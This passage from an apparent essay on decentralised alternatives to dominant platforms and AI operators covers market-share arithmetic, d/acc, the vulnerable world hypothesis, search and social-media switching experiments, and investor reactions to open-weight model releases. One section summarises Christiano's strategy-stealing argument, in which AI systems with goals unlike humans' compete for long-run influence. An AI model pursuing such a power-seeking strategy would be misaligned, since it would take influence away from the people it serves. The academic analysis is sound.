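Suppose a market stays at 100 million users. Maintaining the alternative costs $1 million a year, and each of its users gives $2 a year, so it needs 500,000 users. With a 30-point gap, it has about 550,000 users after 10 years and 408,000 after 11, too few to cover its costs. With a 2-point gap, it lasts about 155 years. If the market were growing fast enough, the alternative might never run out of money.

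This assumes that upkeep costs stay the same. They more or less do for an old-fashioned service such as a paper form. But if people expect an open-weight model to stay close to the best closed one, the cost of each new version rises with the richest companies' spending. Donations may then grow every year and still fall further short. An alternative's survival probably depends more on whether its upkeep costs follow the leader's spending than on the gap in growth.

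### When a small share is dangerous

Relative strength matters in war, so a group that has become seven times richer can still lose to one that has become a hundred times richer. But the poorer group may not need to match its attacker. Defence often takes fewer resources than attack, and a small group can survive if conquering it would take more resources than it is worth to the attacker.

Bidding for scarce resources can lead to the same result more peacefully. Suppose that the supply of electricity is fixed and everyone spends the same fraction of their income on it. If the income of the alternative's users grows at a continuously compounded rate of 20% a year while everyone else's grows at 50%, their share of all income falls from 10% to 0.55% in ten years, and so does their share of the electricity. Their income is about seven times higher, but it buys only about an eighteenth as much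 electricity as before. This is how relative disempowerment, in which people control a falling share of resources, can turn into absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish the two and expect competition for land and energy to connect them.

How much this threatens alternatives depends on whether the supply of a resource can grow and who already owns it. Companies can build more power stations, but nobody can make much more land. A group that already owns its land doesn't have to outbid anyone for it, as long as courts uphold its title and its taxes don't rise with the market price.

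Political influence depends partly on money and partly on the number of voters. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper about AI agents, responds to the fear of gradual disempowerment by noting that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. If so, people could lose economic influence without losing political influence. But voting is one of the controls that Kulveit and colleagues expect to weaken. Voting also helps the users of a minority alternative less than it helps humanity as a whole, because those users need support from people who don't use it.

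For other purposes, a falling share matters little. A downloaded model runs just as well after its market share drops. A hospital that can admit patients on paper gets the same benefit in an outage whether paper accounts for 5% of admissions or 0.05%, as long as the staff still remember how to do it. An alternative that few people use now can also restrain an operator if many users are ready to switch to it.

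### Why the gap might widen

The formula treats the growth gap as fixed. In his December 2025 essay *Balance of Power*, Buterin argues that the gap may now grow with the leader's size. If an organisation with twice a rival's resources can make more than twice the progress, it will be more than twice as large the next year, and its lead will compound.

Buterin writes that power was historically kept from concentrating because large organisations were slow and quarrelsome, and because their knowledge spread to others. Employees changed jobs, competitors took products apart to see how they worked, and poorer countries caught up through trade. He thinks automation makes size easier to manage. Products still spread quickly, but companies keep control over them, because a company can let a billion people use its software without letting any of them inspect or alter it.

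Buterin supports his empirical claim that returns to scale have increased mostly with examples. AI gives some reason to doubt that knowledge has stopped spreading. If the best free models are about six months behind the leaders, as Dash estimated, other developers are evidently still learning how to build such models. Buterin's argument is stronger on control, since using a closed model gives the user none of this knowledge.

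His remedy is to spread control through deliberate policy. His examples are the European Union's requirement that devices use a common charging socket, USB-C, and bans on contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. He also favours "copyleft" licences, which allow anyone to use and modify a program on condition that they share the source code of any modified version they distribute.

Such policies blur the distinction between voluntary alternatives and regulation. They compel the operator to cooperate but leave users free to choose, just as the socket rule compels manufacturers but doesn't make anyone buy a competitor's charger. An alternative's success under such a rule is therefore partly evidence for the rule. Copyleft is closer to a voluntary arrangement because the original author chooses the licence, although it would have little force without courts. Doctorow's adversarial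 interoperability needs even less from the state, mainly the repeal of laws that forbid it.

If the government repealed a mandate, copies of a model that a company had been forced to publish would still work, but the company could immediately cut off a connection it had been forced to provide to its social network. Mandates can also backfire, as in Xu and colleagues' "openness trap", where a developer forced to be open raises its fee. And they offer no protection when the government itself is the operator.

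### Survival by permission

A group that cannot defend itself is free to act only until someone stronger objects. In 1972, supporters of the American libertarian Michael Oliver declared a tax-free Republic of Minerva on a reef in the South Pacific. Tonga annexed the reef within months. Many decentralised alternatives are less exposed because they have no single location, but each of their developers and servers is still within some government's territory.

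Some governments suppress alternatives to protect their own power, but a government could also have a good reason to do so. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear weapon from household materials. Even if almost nobody wanted to use one, a few people would. He hypothesises that technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless countries develop much stronger policing and global governance. He doesn't claim to know that this is true, and he discusses the danger that a government with such powers would abuse them.

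The number of people with access matters more than their share of the population. Suppose each person with a dangerous tool has a one-in-a-million chance each year of using it to cause a catastrophe. If 100,000 people have it, the chance of a catastrophe in a given year is 1 − (1 − 10^(−6))^100,000, or about 9.5%. If 10 million people have it, the chance is over 99.99%. A 1% share of a billion users is 10 million people, so a security agency would not be reassured by the fact that an alternative isn't dominant.

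An operator cannot take back a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, but neither can a government if the model turns out to be dangerous, so governments have a reason to act before it is released. This argument is much weaker against cash or Mastodon, which may help criminals but do not put civilisation at risk. For AI, its strength depends on how much a model adds to what a malicious person could already do, and on whether attack remains easier than defence.

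Buterin's answer is to make defence easier. He introduced *d/acc* in a 2023 essay, *My Techno-Optimism*. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" mainly for defensive and decentralised. He wants people to speed up technologies that protect without giving anyone more power to attack, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and secure software, rather than try to slow all technology down. If a released virus infected few people, or an attacker's AI found few flaws to exploit, governments would have less reason to restrict the tools involved.

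Geography has sometimes offered protection, and Buterin gives the example of Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to invade. Schmookler is less hopeful. He concludes that withdrawal only buys time, because remote peoples kept their way of life only until better transport brought them within reach. Technical defences may have similar limits. Good encryption has long been far easier to use than to break, but someone can find a better attack, and encryption cannot prevent its users from being imprisoned.

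D/acc depends on defensive technology arriving before the attacks it is meant to stop, and Buterin does not rely entirely on that happening. In a January 2025 follow-up, he suggested that the world might need the ability to cut available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency. That would be a drastic use of central authority, even if several international bodies had to agree to it.

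### Copying the stronger side

Another reply is that a group can keep its share by doing whatever its rivals do. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, examined this idea in *The Strategy-Stealing Assumption* (2019). He imagines that humans control 99% of resources and AI systems with different goals control 1%. The assumption is that for any strategy the AI systems could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an equivalent strategy that gains about as much. If the assumption holds, humans would keep about 99% of the influence and could decide later how to use it.

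Christiano looked for cases where the assumption fails, and he lists many. Humans would have to delegate much of the work to their own AI systems, which would not help if they cannot build any that reliably pursue human goals. Humans need food and a habitable planet, while their rivals might not. They also want to enjoy some of their resources now, whereas an AI might save everything. Someone could manipulate them into changing their values, or threaten to destroy things they care about.

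A small decentralised alternative has a further difficulty, because it has to copy a much larger operator. In Christiano's example, the larger side copies the smaller one by splitting into 99 groups of the right size. If the operator spends $9 billion training a model and the alternative has $1 billion, the alternative can hope for a ninth of the result only if returns to scale are constant. If Buterin is right that they are increasing, it gets less. Sharing costs with other small groups could help, as could building on the operator's published research.

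Copying also changes the group that does it. Strategy-stealing is what Schmookler calls imitation, described more optimistically. A group that wants influence over the future can adopt its rivals' methods and lose little, but people who value a service because humans run it cannot preserve it by handing it to an AI. The strategy-stealing reply therefore helps developers of open-weight models, who are happy to use AI, more than it helps the clerk who keeps a supply of paper forms.

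### Rebuilding what people left

Alternatives may also fail because they lack organisation. In his essay for the Cosmos Institute, Chalmers doubts that communities could run their own AI by voluntary agreement, because they would need money, common standards and somebody with the authority to settle disputes over data. He compares their position with that of the nineteenth-century anarchist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon. Marx objected to Proudhon that changing who owns production does not decentralise it if the production process itself has to be centralised. Chalmers also doubts that communities would govern themselves fairly, because the people who attend meetings tend to be activists, academics and professionals.

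Chalmers prefers the kind of arrangement that the political economist Elinor Ostrom found in long-lived systems for sharing fisheries, forests and water. In eastern Spain, local associations of farmers divide the water within each canal and monitor one another's use. Above them, the Water Tribunal of Valencia has met weekly for at least five centuries to settle disputes between communities. For AI, Chalmers would give doctors' organisations, universities and open-source communities authority over uses they understand, and leave a few problems, such as the security of the most powerful models, to governments. One reader objected in the comments that a profession might call a technology unsafe just to protect its members' jobs.

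Ostrom found many arrangements that failed, but the successful ones count against part of Chalmers's argument because they show that people can create and enforce rules themselves. Email and Mastodon also have common standards that no government requires anyone to follow. None of these projects needed a single enormous investment. Chalmers is convincing about the largest AI models, and he accepts that his own proposal would not end the concentration of their production. He is less convincing about social networks or small models that already exist.

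In *No Mods, No Masters*, the legal scholars Grimmelmann and Sobel study the "cyberlibertarian" hope that technology could free online communities from all human control, often by replacing moderators' judgement with fixed rules in software. They argue that moderation is mostly a way of settling disputes between users, and that once a community passes a moderate size, only a bureaucracy can settle enough of them. They compare the way communities keep developing bureaucracies to the way unrelated animals have repeatedly evolved the body shape of a crab.

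Parler, for example, was a social network that promised in 2020 to allow almost any lawful speech, but Masnick reported in Techdirt at the time that it was soon banning people who had come to mock it and announcing rules against obscene usernames and pictures of excrement. Larger companies went through the same change more slowly. In *The New Governors* (2018), law professor Kate Klonick describes how Facebook's early moderators removed whatever made them feel bad, and how the company later replaced this approach with detailed rules and large teams to apply them.

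People who leave can also lose protections they wanted to keep. In 1996 John Perry Barlow, a writer and internet activist, declared that governments' laws did not apply in cyberspace. Julie Cohen argues in *Internet Utopianism and the Practical Inevitability of Law* that this has partly come true, though not as he intended. Market regulations have lost much of their meaning online, but so have guarantees of fundamental rights.

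None of this eliminates an alternative whose users wanted to choose their rules. A Mastodon server with moderators and a complaints procedure is still useful to someone who dislikes the operator's moderators, especially if she can move to another server when she dislikes the new ones too. However, moderation can be expensive for small servers. If a server needs at least one moderator at $60,000 a year, that minimum comes to $60 per user with 1,000 users but 60 cents with 100,000. Volunteers can moderate for free while they have the energy, but once they stop, users have a reason to gather on the largest servers even if nobody forces them to.

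## Experiments on why users stay

People may stay with a large service because it is better, because their friends use it, because moving is a nuisance, or because they have never thought about leaving. All four look the same from outside, but experimenters can tell them apart by changing one thing for a randomly chosen group and comparing that group with everyone else.

### Paying people to try Bing

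Web search has almost no network gap, because nobody needs their friends to use the same search engine. Changing a browser's default takes about a minute. Under the leaving condition, people should therefore stay with Google only if they think it is better. Google has about 90% of the world market and says this reflects its quality. Antitrust authorities partly blame the contracts that make it the default.

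Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,354 desktop users in the United States in spring 2024 for *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*. Each installed a browser extension that recorded their searches for two months. The analysis covers the 1,461 users who had one clear main search engine and kept the extension installed to the end. Of these, 96% used Google.

The researchers assigned the Google users to groups at random. They asked the Active Choice group which search engine they wanted as their default and showed them how to set it. They offered the Switch Bonus group $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing, Microsoft's search engine, for two weeks, and then asked them to choose again with no money at stake. The Default Change group could earn $10 by making Bing their default for two days. Nobody reminded them about the setting afterwards, so anyone who wanted Google back had to remember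 to change it.

| Group | What the researchers did | Bing's share of searches near the end |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Explained how to change bookmarks | About 1% |
| Active Choice | Asked people to choose | 2.5% |
| Switch Bonus | Paid for two weeks of Bing, then asked people to choose | 22% |
| Default Change | Paid for two days of Bing, then left people alone | About 40% |

Removing the effort of switching made almost no difference, as only 1.2% of Google users switched when the researchers made them choose. That is about two people out of 149, so the figure is rough, but the true rate is unlikely to be above 5%.

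Offering people money to use Bing had a large effect. An offer of $1 gave Bing 31% of the group's searches during the two weeks, which suggests that many people hardly care which search engine they use. Others care a lot, since even $25 raised Bing's share only to 74%.

Of the people who switched for the bonus, 33% kept Bing when the payments stopped and they had to choose again. People who accept money to use Bing probably already disliked it less than average, so it is fairer to compare the whole groups, including those who refused the offer. The gap is still wide, at 22% of everyone offered the bonus against 2.5% of the comparison group, and the difference between the groups is a paid period using Bing. When the researchers later asked some of those who stayed for their reasons, 66% said Bing was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it.

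An alternative that nobody has tried therefore gives users little reason to switch, even if it is free and switching takes a minute. Users stay because of how much better they believe their current product is. This qualifies the result that an alternative with no users can restrain an operator, because people also have to think the alternative is good. These Google users had underrated Bing, which most of them had never seriously used. Google spends about $26 billion a year to be the default on browsers and Android phones. Allcott and colleagues conclude that being the default helps Google largely because its users never find out what Bing is like.

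### Users who never choose

The Default Change group used Bing more than the Switch Bonus group, although its members had been paid for only two days, probably because many of them never got round to changing back. In the exit survey, 38% of those still on Bing said they preferred it, while 42% said they had forgotten to return to Google or found switching too much effort.

Allcott and colleagues estimate that 34% of users never reconsider their search engine, with a 95% confidence interval from 20% to 41%. A rough calculation from the group figures gives nearly the same answer. Bing had 73% of the Default Change group's searches during the two paid days. If 22% would have stayed by choice, as in the Switch Bonus group, the other 51% would have preferred Google. Bing still had 40% at the end, so about a third of that 51% (18 of 51) had not gone back to Google.

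Asking users to choose changes little, even though a third of them pay no attention, because most inattentive Google users would pick Google anyway. Inattention keeps users on whichever service is already the default, which is sometimes the smaller one. When the researchers made Bing users choose, 14% left for Google.

Inattentive users also make an alternative a weaker check on an operator, because they stay even if the terms get worse. In the earlier example, the operator holds back only if 73% of users are ready to leave. If 34% were permanently inattentive, at most 66% could be ready to leave. Some people who ignore a browser setting would presumably notice a large price rise, though, so the share who would stay through a serious deterioration is probably smaller than 34%.

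The researchers also used the extension to make Bing worse for about half of the people in the $10 group, reversing the order of the ordinary results on every page without telling them. These people rated Bing lower than the others did. After the payments ended, Bing's share among them was only 3.4 percentage points lower, a difference that could be due to chance, although a loss of up to 9 points would also fit the data. Allcott and colleagues cite a 2024 US court ruling that describes a similar result from Google's own experiments, in which a significant drop in quality would have cost the company little revenue. If users respond this weakly, an operator can let its service get much worse before many of them leave, but an alternative may also be able to keep its users without matching the operator's quality.

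### What would get people to try something else

Allcott and colleagues fitted a model to these results and used it to simulate several remedies for the US desktop market. The last column of the table shows how much better or worse off, in money terms, each remedy would make the average user.

| Simulated change | Google's share | Gain per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | – |
| Chrome asks users to choose a search engine when they install it | 87.6% | $0.07 |
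| Google shares its search and click data with Bing | 88.9% | $0.01 |
| Bing is the default in every browser | 50.1% | −$72.93 |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then the browser asks users to choose | 74.1% | $0.06 |

An ordinary choice screen, like the one the European Union has required on Android phones, has little effect because people pick the name they know. Making Bing the default cuts Google's share by nearly half, but it leaves inattentive people stuck with Bing even if they strongly prefer Google. The delayed choice screen lowers Google's share by about 15 points and leaves users almost no worse off, because they have tried Bing by the time they decide. Google's share ends up slightly below the 75.8% estimated in the model for a market where everyone pays attention and knows how good both engines are.

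These remedies need a regulator, so they are not evidence about voluntary alternatives, but the principle may carry over to them. For example, a university could give new staff an account on its own Mastodon server, let them use it for a term and then ask whether they want to keep it.

The participants were younger and better educated than average, and they answer surveys for money, so a $10 offer might influence them more than it would other people. The study leaves out phones, where changing the default may be harder. Three of the five researchers once worked at Microsoft Research, and another has done litigation consulting for Google.

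### The collective trap

How much a person loses by leaving a social network depends on who else leaves, whereas a person can change search engines alone and lose nothing. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) set out to measure this dependence among American college students who used TikTok or Instagram.

They offered each student a series of sums to deactivate their account for four weeks, and narrowed the lowest sum the student would accept to a $20 range. For a student selected to take part, a computer would then draw an offer at random. If the offer was higher than the student's price, the student would deactivate and receive the full offer. Students therefore had no reason to overstate their price, because doing so could not raise the payment and might lose them an offer they would have accepted.

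The researchers repeated the exercise for a larger deactivation. They said it would go ahead if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at the university. In one version, each student named a price for deactivating, knowing that the researchers would ask all the other participating students to deactivate for money too. In the other, one student would decide for everybody. The researchers would pay the others just enough to make up for their loss, so that student did not have to worry about leaving them worse off.

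| What happens for four weeks | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
| The student leaves alone | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| The student leaves after the others have had an offer to leave too | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| The student and all the others leave together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

People who wanted $55 to give up TikTok by themselves would have paid $24 to have it disappear from their campus. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which each person is better off using the product as long as others do but would prefer that nobody had it. Among users who said they would prefer a world without the app, the most common reason for staying was fear of missing out, which 76% gave for Instagram and 40% for TikTok.

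The result is stronger for TikTok, where 60% of users would have paid for everyone to leave, compared with 46% of Instagram users. The median Instagram user still placed a small positive value on keeping the app. Among students who did not use TikTok, the share willing to pay for everyone to leave it was higher, at 83%. The equivalent figure for Instagram was 56%, but it comes from only 25 non-users. In a parallel test, students valued map apps positively even when everyone would have lost them together, which suggests that they were not just expressing a dislike of phones or big technology companies.

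Economists usually measure a service's value by asking how much people would need to be paid to give it up while everyone else keeps using it. By that measure TikTok looks very valuable, but part of the $55 is compensation for being left out. An operator can increase that part without improving the service. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of iPhones, which show messages from Android phones in green bubbles instead of blue ones, marking out anyone who has not bought an iPhone. In a policy summary, *Product market traps in social media*, they argue for regulating such design features.

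The middle row of the table suggests that agreeing to leave together may not be enough for users to escape. Students still wanted $39 to give up TikTok even if their friends left too, so friends were not the only thing keeping them there. After a joint departure, the average student would have been tempted to go back, and if enough of them did, the students would be trapped again. This is a harder problem than the one Doctorow describes, in which friends are stuck only because nobody wants to go first. However, the rest of the world would still have been on TikTok, and the students had no substitute to move to as a group. A good alternative might have made it easier to stay away.

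The joint deactivation never took place, because the researchers did not reach two-thirds of the students at any university. They acknowledge that their instructions, which made the deactivation sound likely, came close to deception. Students in the Instagram survey put the chance at 45% on average, and those who thought it more likely did not value the app more highly, so disbelief probably does not explain the result. Selection is a bigger worry, because only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused may have valued the apps more. The TikTok answers are also hard to reconcile with one another, since only 33% of users said they would prefer a world without TikTok. Perhaps many of them wanted a month's break from the app more than they wanted it gone.

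### When everyone leaves TikTok at once

In early January 2025, a US law was about to ban TikTok nationwide unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court had yet to rule. This gave researchers a rare opportunity to ask about a mass departure that people thought might happen. Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues surveyed 900 American TikTok users aged 18 to 27 for *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (2025, revised April 2026). On average, the users thought the ban had a 46% chance of taking effect.

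The researchers assigned each person one app other than TikTok (Instagram, YouTube or Snapchat) and asked how much they would have to be paid to give it up for four weeks. Each person answered for three situations: TikTok stayed available, they alone gave up TikTok, and everyone in the country lost it. For each comparison, the table gives the percentage of people who valued the assigned app more in the first situation named than in the second, minus the percentage who valued it less.

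| App | Leaving TikTok alone, compared with keeping it | A ban for everyone, compared with keeping TikTok | A ban for everyone, compared with leaving alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 13.9 | 48.1 | 25.0 |
| YouTube | 24.4 | 41.8 | 16.0 |
| Snapchat | −0.7 | 14.8 | 15.5 |

All three apps gained more value when everyone left TikTok together than when one person left alone. The difference was clearest for Snapchat. On average, it was no substitute for someone leaving TikTok alone, because people use TikTok mostly for entertainment and Snapchat mostly to talk to friends, but it became a substitute once their friends had lost TikTok too.

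In a follow-up survey of 601 TikTok users in March 2026, the researchers asked what would matter most about a ban. For YouTube, 60.5% chose the arrival of video creators, and for Snapchat, 58.8% chose the arrival of friends. Instagram users were more evenly divided. A small alternative may therefore need to attract different people depending on what it is for. A video service has to win over a few thousand popular creators, whereas a messaging service needs particular groups of friends.

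Studies of people leaving one at a time will therefore tend to underestimate how useful alternatives can be. An app that seems useless to someone who leaves alone may be adequate for a group that moves together, as Bluesky was for Nemec once her colleagues had moved. An operator that judges its rivals by how few users leave individually could make the same mistake.

These results are less encouraging for small alternatives than they first appear. Instagram belongs to Meta and YouTube to Google, and nearly everyone in the study already used both. People who expect a mass departure want to go where they expect others to go, which will usually be somewhere large and familiar. Survey respondents said 76% of their TikTok friends were also on Instagram. A federated network with 2% of those friends would have gained much less from the ban, unless a group had agreed in advance to move there.

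The survey recorded how much people valued the apps and what they expected to do. The researchers could not use the ban to test these answers, because TikTok was offline for only about 14 hours before the government postponed enforcement. Instead, they studied behaviour in a two-week challenge at the University of Chicago in autumn 2024, in which students limited themselves to an hour a day on Instagram and TikTok combined. More than 800 students joined, about 11% of undergraduates, and the analysis covers 106 of them. Their use of the two apps fell by 31.7 minutes a day, while their use of other social apps rose by 27.3 minutes, or 86% of the reduction. In earlier experiments where people gave up an app individually, this share ranged from 9% to 41%.

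The challenge had no randomised control group, so the comparison is weak. The students' total screen time rose by about 13 minutes a day, which a limit on two apps is unlikely to have caused by itself. Something else, such as the amount of coursework, may have changed during those weeks. The company that ran the challenge was also developing an app based on it. Bursztyn is the company's founder and chief executive, Gentzkow advises it, and both own shares in it.

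### Borrowing from the market leader

Some alternatives depend on their competitors. DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises more privacy, gets search suggestions from Bing. This lets a small service offer more than it could build alone, but the supplier may be able to cut it off.

Lei, Chen and Sen (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, examined what happens when a company's supply of external data stops. They worked with a large Chinese technology company that had a fairly new search product inside its app. The app suggested completions as users typed their queries. Some suggestions came from the company's own system and others from China's leading search engine, which charged for each request.

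In a 108-day experiment in 2021, the company randomly divided more than 2.3 million users into two groups. One group kept seeing search suggestions from both the company and the market leader, while the other saw only the company's own. Users could not tell where a suggestion came from. The second group's click rate on suggestions was 4.6% lower on average in relative terms, so a rate of 50% would have fallen to about 47.7%. These users searched just as often, but they pressed the search button more instead of picking a suggestion.

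The loss shrank from 8% or 9% in the first three weeks to about 4% by the end. Lei and colleagues found that the loss was smaller for queries that people had already searched for often, which suggests that the company's system improved as it collected more of its own data. They tested several other explanations, such as users getting used to worse suggestions, and found little support for them. New users, who had had no time to get used to worse suggestions, showed the same pattern.

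If they are right, relying on the leader had been holding the company back. Its system learned from clicks on its own suggestions, but users had sometimes been clicking on the borrowed ones instead. The system could not easily learn from the borrowed suggestions because it received only the finished text. A supplier may also forbid such learning by contract. Lei and colleagues point to OpenAI's terms, which prohibit customers from using its models' output to develop a competing product.

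This is fairly encouraging for alternatives that fear losing access, but the company was unusually well placed to recover. Its search product had about 100 million monthly users, so it could collect data far faster than a volunteer project with 10,000. Suggestions are also a convenience, whereas a search engine that lost its supply of actual results might have nothing to show while it gathered data.

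How much borrowed data helps an alternative probably depends on how much data it already has. In Allcott and colleagues' simulation, giving Bing all of Google's data barely changed anything. *How Important are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality* reports more positive results from an experiment with a much smaller search engine. The small engine matched Google on some kinds of query but did worse on rare ones, which made up 74% of the traffic. More data about rare queries improved its results.

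The two findings are compatible. Allcott and colleagues estimate that each doubling of the data improves results by roughly the same amount. Access to Google's data would give Bing about nine times as much data as it has now, or a little over three doublings. A search engine with a thousandth of Google's data would gain about ten doublings. But better results are of little use to an alternative if nobody tries it, and both papers conclude that sharing data would not be enough to make search competitive.

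### Experiments nobody has run

None of these experiments tested a decentralised alternative. Bing belongs to one of the world's largest companies, and its users get the complete product from the first day, whereas a newcomer to Mastodon who knows nobody there gets a nearly empty feed. Most of the academics who moved there from Twitter later cut back or returned. Trying a social network alone may confirm a user's low opinion of it, so the finding from the search experiments probably applies to social networks only when people try them in groups.

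Researchers could test this by paying some groups of friends to spend two months on a federated network together and paying other people to join it alone. Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues call for a randomised comparison of this general kind. The experiment would also have to be long enough, because early results may not last. If Lei and colleagues had stopped after three weeks, they would have estimated the cost of losing access at about twice its later level. Similarly, two months of searches cannot show whether people who kept Bing will still be using it in two years.

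A longer trial would still not show how the operator would respond to losing users. Google did not know which few hundred people had been paid to use Bing, and had no reason to care. If it stood to lose 15% of the market, it might improve its results, pay users to stay or make Bing harder to reach. Allcott and colleagues do not model such responses, though they expect them to reduce the predicted shifts in market share. These responses matter most to the claim that alternatives hold operators in check, because a user who moves to Bing escapes Google's terms, but the terms for remaining users improve only if Google decides it has to compete to keep them.

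## Market evidence on how incumbents respond

To test whether operators treat customers better when an alternative appears or might appear, economists compare places that a rival threatened to enter with places that it did not. They have done this for airlines and US broadband.

### Fares before Southwest arrives

Southwest Airlines, a low-cost US carrier, expanded one airport at a time. If it already flew from Cleveland and then started flying from Washington Dulles, airlines on the Cleveland–Dulles route could guess that it would soon fly that route too. Goolsbee and Syverson (2005, revised 2008), in *How do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry?*, used such cases to study the threat of competition separately from competition itself. In ticket data from 1993 to 2004, once Southwest served both airports, its chance of starting the route in any given quarter rose to 18.5%, about 70 times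 the rate for other routes. This gave it a better than even chance of starting the route within a year.

More than half of the fall in major airlines' fares on a route came before Southwest began flying it. By the quarter in which Southwest first served both of the route's airports, the major airlines' average fare was 17% lower than two to three years earlier. It ended up 29% lower after Southwest began flying the route. Fares started to drop about three quarters before Southwest served both airports, which fits its habit of announcing a new airport about six months before its first flight there.

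The airlines cut fares on threatened routes but not on routes from a neighbouring airport, so a threat to flights from Chicago Midway did not lower fares at Chicago O'Hare. This is close to ideal evidence that an alternative constrains an operator. It also counts against the view, common among critics of contestable market theory, that a sensible company waits for a competitor to arrive before cutting prices.

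It is less clear why the airlines cut fares before Southwest arrived. If they hoped to keep it out, they would have had no reason to cut early on routes where its arrival was certain. Fares on those routes did not fall sharply in advance, but Goolsbee and Syverson had too few such routes to rule out a cut as large as on the others.

Southwest is also a favourable example for advocates of small alternatives. It was a large, growing company that could expect to fill its planes, and a passenger can switch airlines without losing a network of friends. The incumbent airlines might well have ignored a rival likely to carry 2% of their passengers.

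### Cable companies and city networks

Studies of US cable and broadband companies have produced conflicting results. Many American cities own an electricity company, which makes it easier for them to build a communications network, but some states restrict cities from building one. Researchers can therefore compare private companies that face a likely public competitor with companies that don't.

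Seamans (2012), in *Fighting City Hall*, studied more than 3,000 cable television systems while companies were converting one-way networks to carry data in both directions. Companies upgraded sooner where the city might enter the market. An earlier version, *Entry Deterrence and New Technology Deployment in Cable Tv Markets*, put the difference at 20% and reported that it disappeared when a state restricted city networks. However, the companies that upgraded early were then slower to sell the new services the upgrade made possible, so they seem to have been more interested in deterring the city than in serving their customers.

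Landgraf (2020) found the opposite for internet speeds. Private cable and telephone companies offered lower maximum speeds in cities that owned their electricity company. This difference also disappeared where state rules made it harder for cities to enter the market. So in both cases the private companies appear to have reacted to the threat of city entry, but in opposite directions.

Zou (2025), in *Dynamic Competition in Networked Markets*, modelled broadband in the Boston area from 2015 to 2019 and simulated a city-owned fibre network. In the simulation, fibre reached 10% more households, but the main cable company cut its spending on upgrades by 10% and its speeds by 11%. Consumers were worse off overall, and poorer households suffered most. Competition between private companies using the same technology raised the benefit to consumers by 19% in the model, mostly because more of them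 could get service and had more plans to choose from.

Part of the disagreement may come from what each study measured. If companies upgrade their cables early but sell the faster service late, a count of upgrades will show a response that a survey of speeds on offer will miss. The companies' expectations probably matter too, because an upgrade takes years to pay for itself. It makes sense if it will deter the city from entering, but not if the city will enter anyway and take half the customers. A fare cut is much less risky because an airline can reverse it the next day.

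Some threats are also too weak to make incumbents react much. *Measuring Incumbent ISP Response to Municipal Broadband Opt-out Referenda in Colorado* (2020) reports that voters in more than 140 Colorado communities had chosen to let their local governments offer broadband, but only one city had launched a network.

Evidence from these older markets suggests looking at AI prices and investment separately. When an open-weight model appears, an operator might cut its prices quickly but either increase or reduce its spending on quality.

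### Two Chinese models, eighteen months apart

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons at length before it answers. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and science. On 16 July 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, launched Kimi K3 and promised to publish the weights later that month. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3*, Taboga (2026), an economist at Italy's central bank, argues that investors learned different things from the two releases because R1 was very cheap and K3 was not.

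AI companies charge developers by the token, a fragment of text that is usually shorter than a word. The table gives prices at each release in dollars per million tokens.

| Release | Model | Open weights? | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | Yes | $0.55 | $2.19 |
| January 2025 | OpenAI o1-preview | No | $15.00 | $60.00 |
| January 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | $3.00 | $15.00 |
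| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Yes | $3.00 | $15.00 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | No | $5.00 | $30.00 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | No | $10.00 | $50.00 |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Yes | $1.40 | $4.40 |

R1 cost about one twenty-seventh as much as o1-preview. K3's price was about half that of GPT-5.6 Sol, but K3 uses a lot of tokens, so the actual saving is smaller. Running one standard set of tests cost $2,437 with K3, 29% less than the $3,443 it cost with GPT-5.6 Sol. The same tests cost $712 with GLM-5.2, a somewhat weaker open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. K3 was also the slowest of the six models Taboga compared in July 2026.

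Share prices fell after both releases, but different companies suffered:

| | R1 (24–27 January 2025) | K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 index | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia (AI chips) | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| OpenAI (futures) | – | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | – | −1.8% |
| Alibaba | 2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | – | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | – | −35.1% |

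DeepSeek had reported training costs of less than $6 million, excluding earlier research, while estimates for comparable American models were well over $100 million. Investors took this as a sign that the industry would need fewer chips and sold Nvidia shares, though analysts later doubted that the comparison was fair. K3 came with no claim of cheaper training. In Taboga's reading, it added one more good supplier at the existing price, which was worst for Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese developers with similar models and little else to sell. Shares in Alibaba, which also publishes open-weight models but has a huge shopping and cloud business, barely moved.

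Taboga does not treat these figures as effects of the releases, because companies were reporting their earnings in both periods, and in July 2026 investors were also reassessing chip companies while the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. He does not mention the prospect of a price war. On 15 July, the day before K3 appeared, *Sam Altman signals OpenAI price war* (Chang, 2026) reported that OpenAI was considering a 75% price cut on its flagship software. This could easily have hurt Zhipu and MiniMax even if Moonshot had released nothing.

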